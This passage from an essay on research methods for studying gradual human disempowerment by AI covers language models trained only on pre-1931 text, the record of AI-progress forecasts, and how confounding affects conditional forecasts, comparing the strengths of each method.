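Ordinary forecasting questions can give away the answer. Duvenaud's example is that he wouldn't worry about Lithuania invading Canada until somebody from the future asked him about it. Predicting open-ended text such as headlines helps avoid this, because the model has to spread its probability over everything a newspaper might print. But style then affects the score, and a model could lose points just for failing to guess a president's new nickname.

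Telling a current model to ignore everything after 1930 doesn't work well, though it would be much easier. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, found signs that later knowledge leaks into models' predictions of past elections. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 470 forecasting questions and concluded that asking models to disregard what they know doesn't work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) found that a model's true cutoff can be a few months later than its official one, so the official date isn't reliable either.

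In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a language model they trained only on text from before 1931, using 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). As of April 2026, it was the largest model limited to old text that they knew of. They gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured its surprise, a score that rises by one bit each time the probability the model assigns to the text halves. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's answers describe a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships and railways.

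*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern, using its own model and 2,344 events. Surprise rose after the cutoff in models trained on old text but stayed fairly flat in a modern one.

These results mostly show that the models have less information about later events, not that they can predict them. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which covers classical Chinese, found that models of older text gave later events lower probabilities whether or not their training data stopped at the cutoff, so some of the drop must have another cause. A better test of foresight would give the model pairs of headlines in the same style, one real and one invented, and measure how often it assigns the real one the higher probability.

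Modern text can also leak into the training data, since an old book may have a modern introduction and a modern book may be listed with the wrong date. An earlier version of talkie could describe Roosevelt's New Deal, and the current version has some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Old text is also scarce. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Techniques that help such a model may not help a far stronger one.

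If the method works, it could show which kinds of social change are predictable ten years ahead. Duvenaud also hopes that a forecaster that had a good record and was trusted by all sides would make it easier for politicians to agree on measures that require sacrifice. But people were necessary throughout the decades available for testing, so successfully predicting 1940 from 1930 would be only modest evidence about a world where people are no longer necessary.

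### How good AI forecasts have been

Forecasts of AI progress matter because much of the research depends on how long people have. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these forecasts, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

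| Forecast | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Todd's, for a hard mathematics benchmark (FrontierMath) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd's, for a programming benchmark (LiveCodeBench Pro) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters', for OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
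| AI researchers', for solving an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Most forecasters', for GDP and employment | No large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Some forecasts were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40% and the result was 40.7%, although forecasters underestimated a cybersecurity benchmark by 20 percentage points. Todd's misses also share a cause. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, and it did. The misses are therefore more like one large surprise than several independent ones, and they don't prove that the next forecasts will also be too slow.

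The last row of the table matters most for gradual disempowerment. Forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve, but so far they have been right that the economy would carry on much as before. People lose influence only when institutions use AI in their place, and nobody has a good record of predicting how long institutions take to do that once the technology is ready.

A project can therefore fail the fourth test without warning. Suppose a basic income trial takes eight years, and forecasters expect governments to need the results in 12 years. If change comes twice as fast, governments will have to decide in six years, two years before the trial ends. It is safer to design studies that produce useful results every year or two. It is also safer to forecast the time between events as well as their dates, such as how long after AI matches accountants firms will stop training them.

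### Conditional forecasts

Research on institutions often needs conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one thing is if another happens. AI is making such forecasts easier to get. On ordinary questions, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, which is not a statistically significant lead. In spring 2025 the gap was about 20 points. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier, and that experts still think it is worse at them than the best people.

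Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show what causes what. Suppose half of all countries will suffer mass job losses, and 80% of those will introduce a basic income, compared with 20% of the rest. Citizens will lose political influence in 70% of the countries with job losses and 20% of the others, and basic income has no effect on this. A perfect forecast would still give a 60% chance of lost influence in countries with a basic income and 30% in those without.

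| | Citizens lose influence |
|---|---|
| Countries that introduce a basic income | 60% |
| Countries that don't | 30% |

Job losses could both lead a country to introduce a basic income and cause its citizens to lose influence. An accurate forecaster might then say that citizens are twice as likely to lose influence if their country introduces a basic income. A government that took this as advice would reject a harmless policy.

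Forecasters can deal with this by asking separately about countries with and without job losses, which would make the difference disappear. Real cases have many possible causes, and ten yes-or-no factors already give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for AI. Somebody still has to think of the right factors, and Alexander knows of no study of how well this approach works.

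The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI's causal forecasts on Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which is impossible in the real world. Unlike players of the game, though, real societies can rewrite their rules.

Another solution is to forecast the effects of a policy assigned by lottery. If a government chose at random which towns got a basic income, job losses couldn't influence the choice, so the difference between the forecasts for towns with and without it would estimate the policy's effect. Researchers could also score both forecasts afterwards. Usually they can score only one, because a country either adopts a policy or doesn't.

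### Which questions each method can reach

| | Agreed quantity | Data | Variation | In time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | For land, seats and wealth, but not influence | Good for some countries | A little, mostly within each case | Yes |
| Simulated societies | Yes, since researchers choose it | Plenty on agents, little on whether they resemble people | As much as researchers want | Yes |
| Models trained on past text | For recorded events | Scarce, with leaks | Very little, since history happened once | Perhaps, if the models improve quickly |
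| Forecasts of AI progress | For benchmarks and revenue | Good | Unnecessary for predicting a date | Yes, but the date may be wrong |
| Conditional forecasts | If the question is precise | Only where the condition comes true | Only with a lottery or the right list of causes | Yes |

History is best for finding out whether something has ever happened and in what order people lost different kinds of power. Simulations are best for checking whether a set of assumptions leads to the result a theory predicts, and for studying AI agents themselves. Forecasts are most useful for questions that will be clearly answered within a few years, such as whether a particular law will pass. Only simulations can provide varied cases for studying what a government would do if it needed nobody, but there are no real cases to check the results against.

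Combining methods would help with some narrower questions. Duvenaud says the aristocrats could see what was happening to them, but that is easy to think in hindsight. If enough clean text from before 1880 survives, researchers could train a model only on that text and ask it who would control the House of Commons in 1920. If it predicted that landowners would probably lose control, the warning signs were already in print while landowners still held most of the seats. If it didn't, that would be weaker evidence that the signs weren't there, because the model might have missed them.
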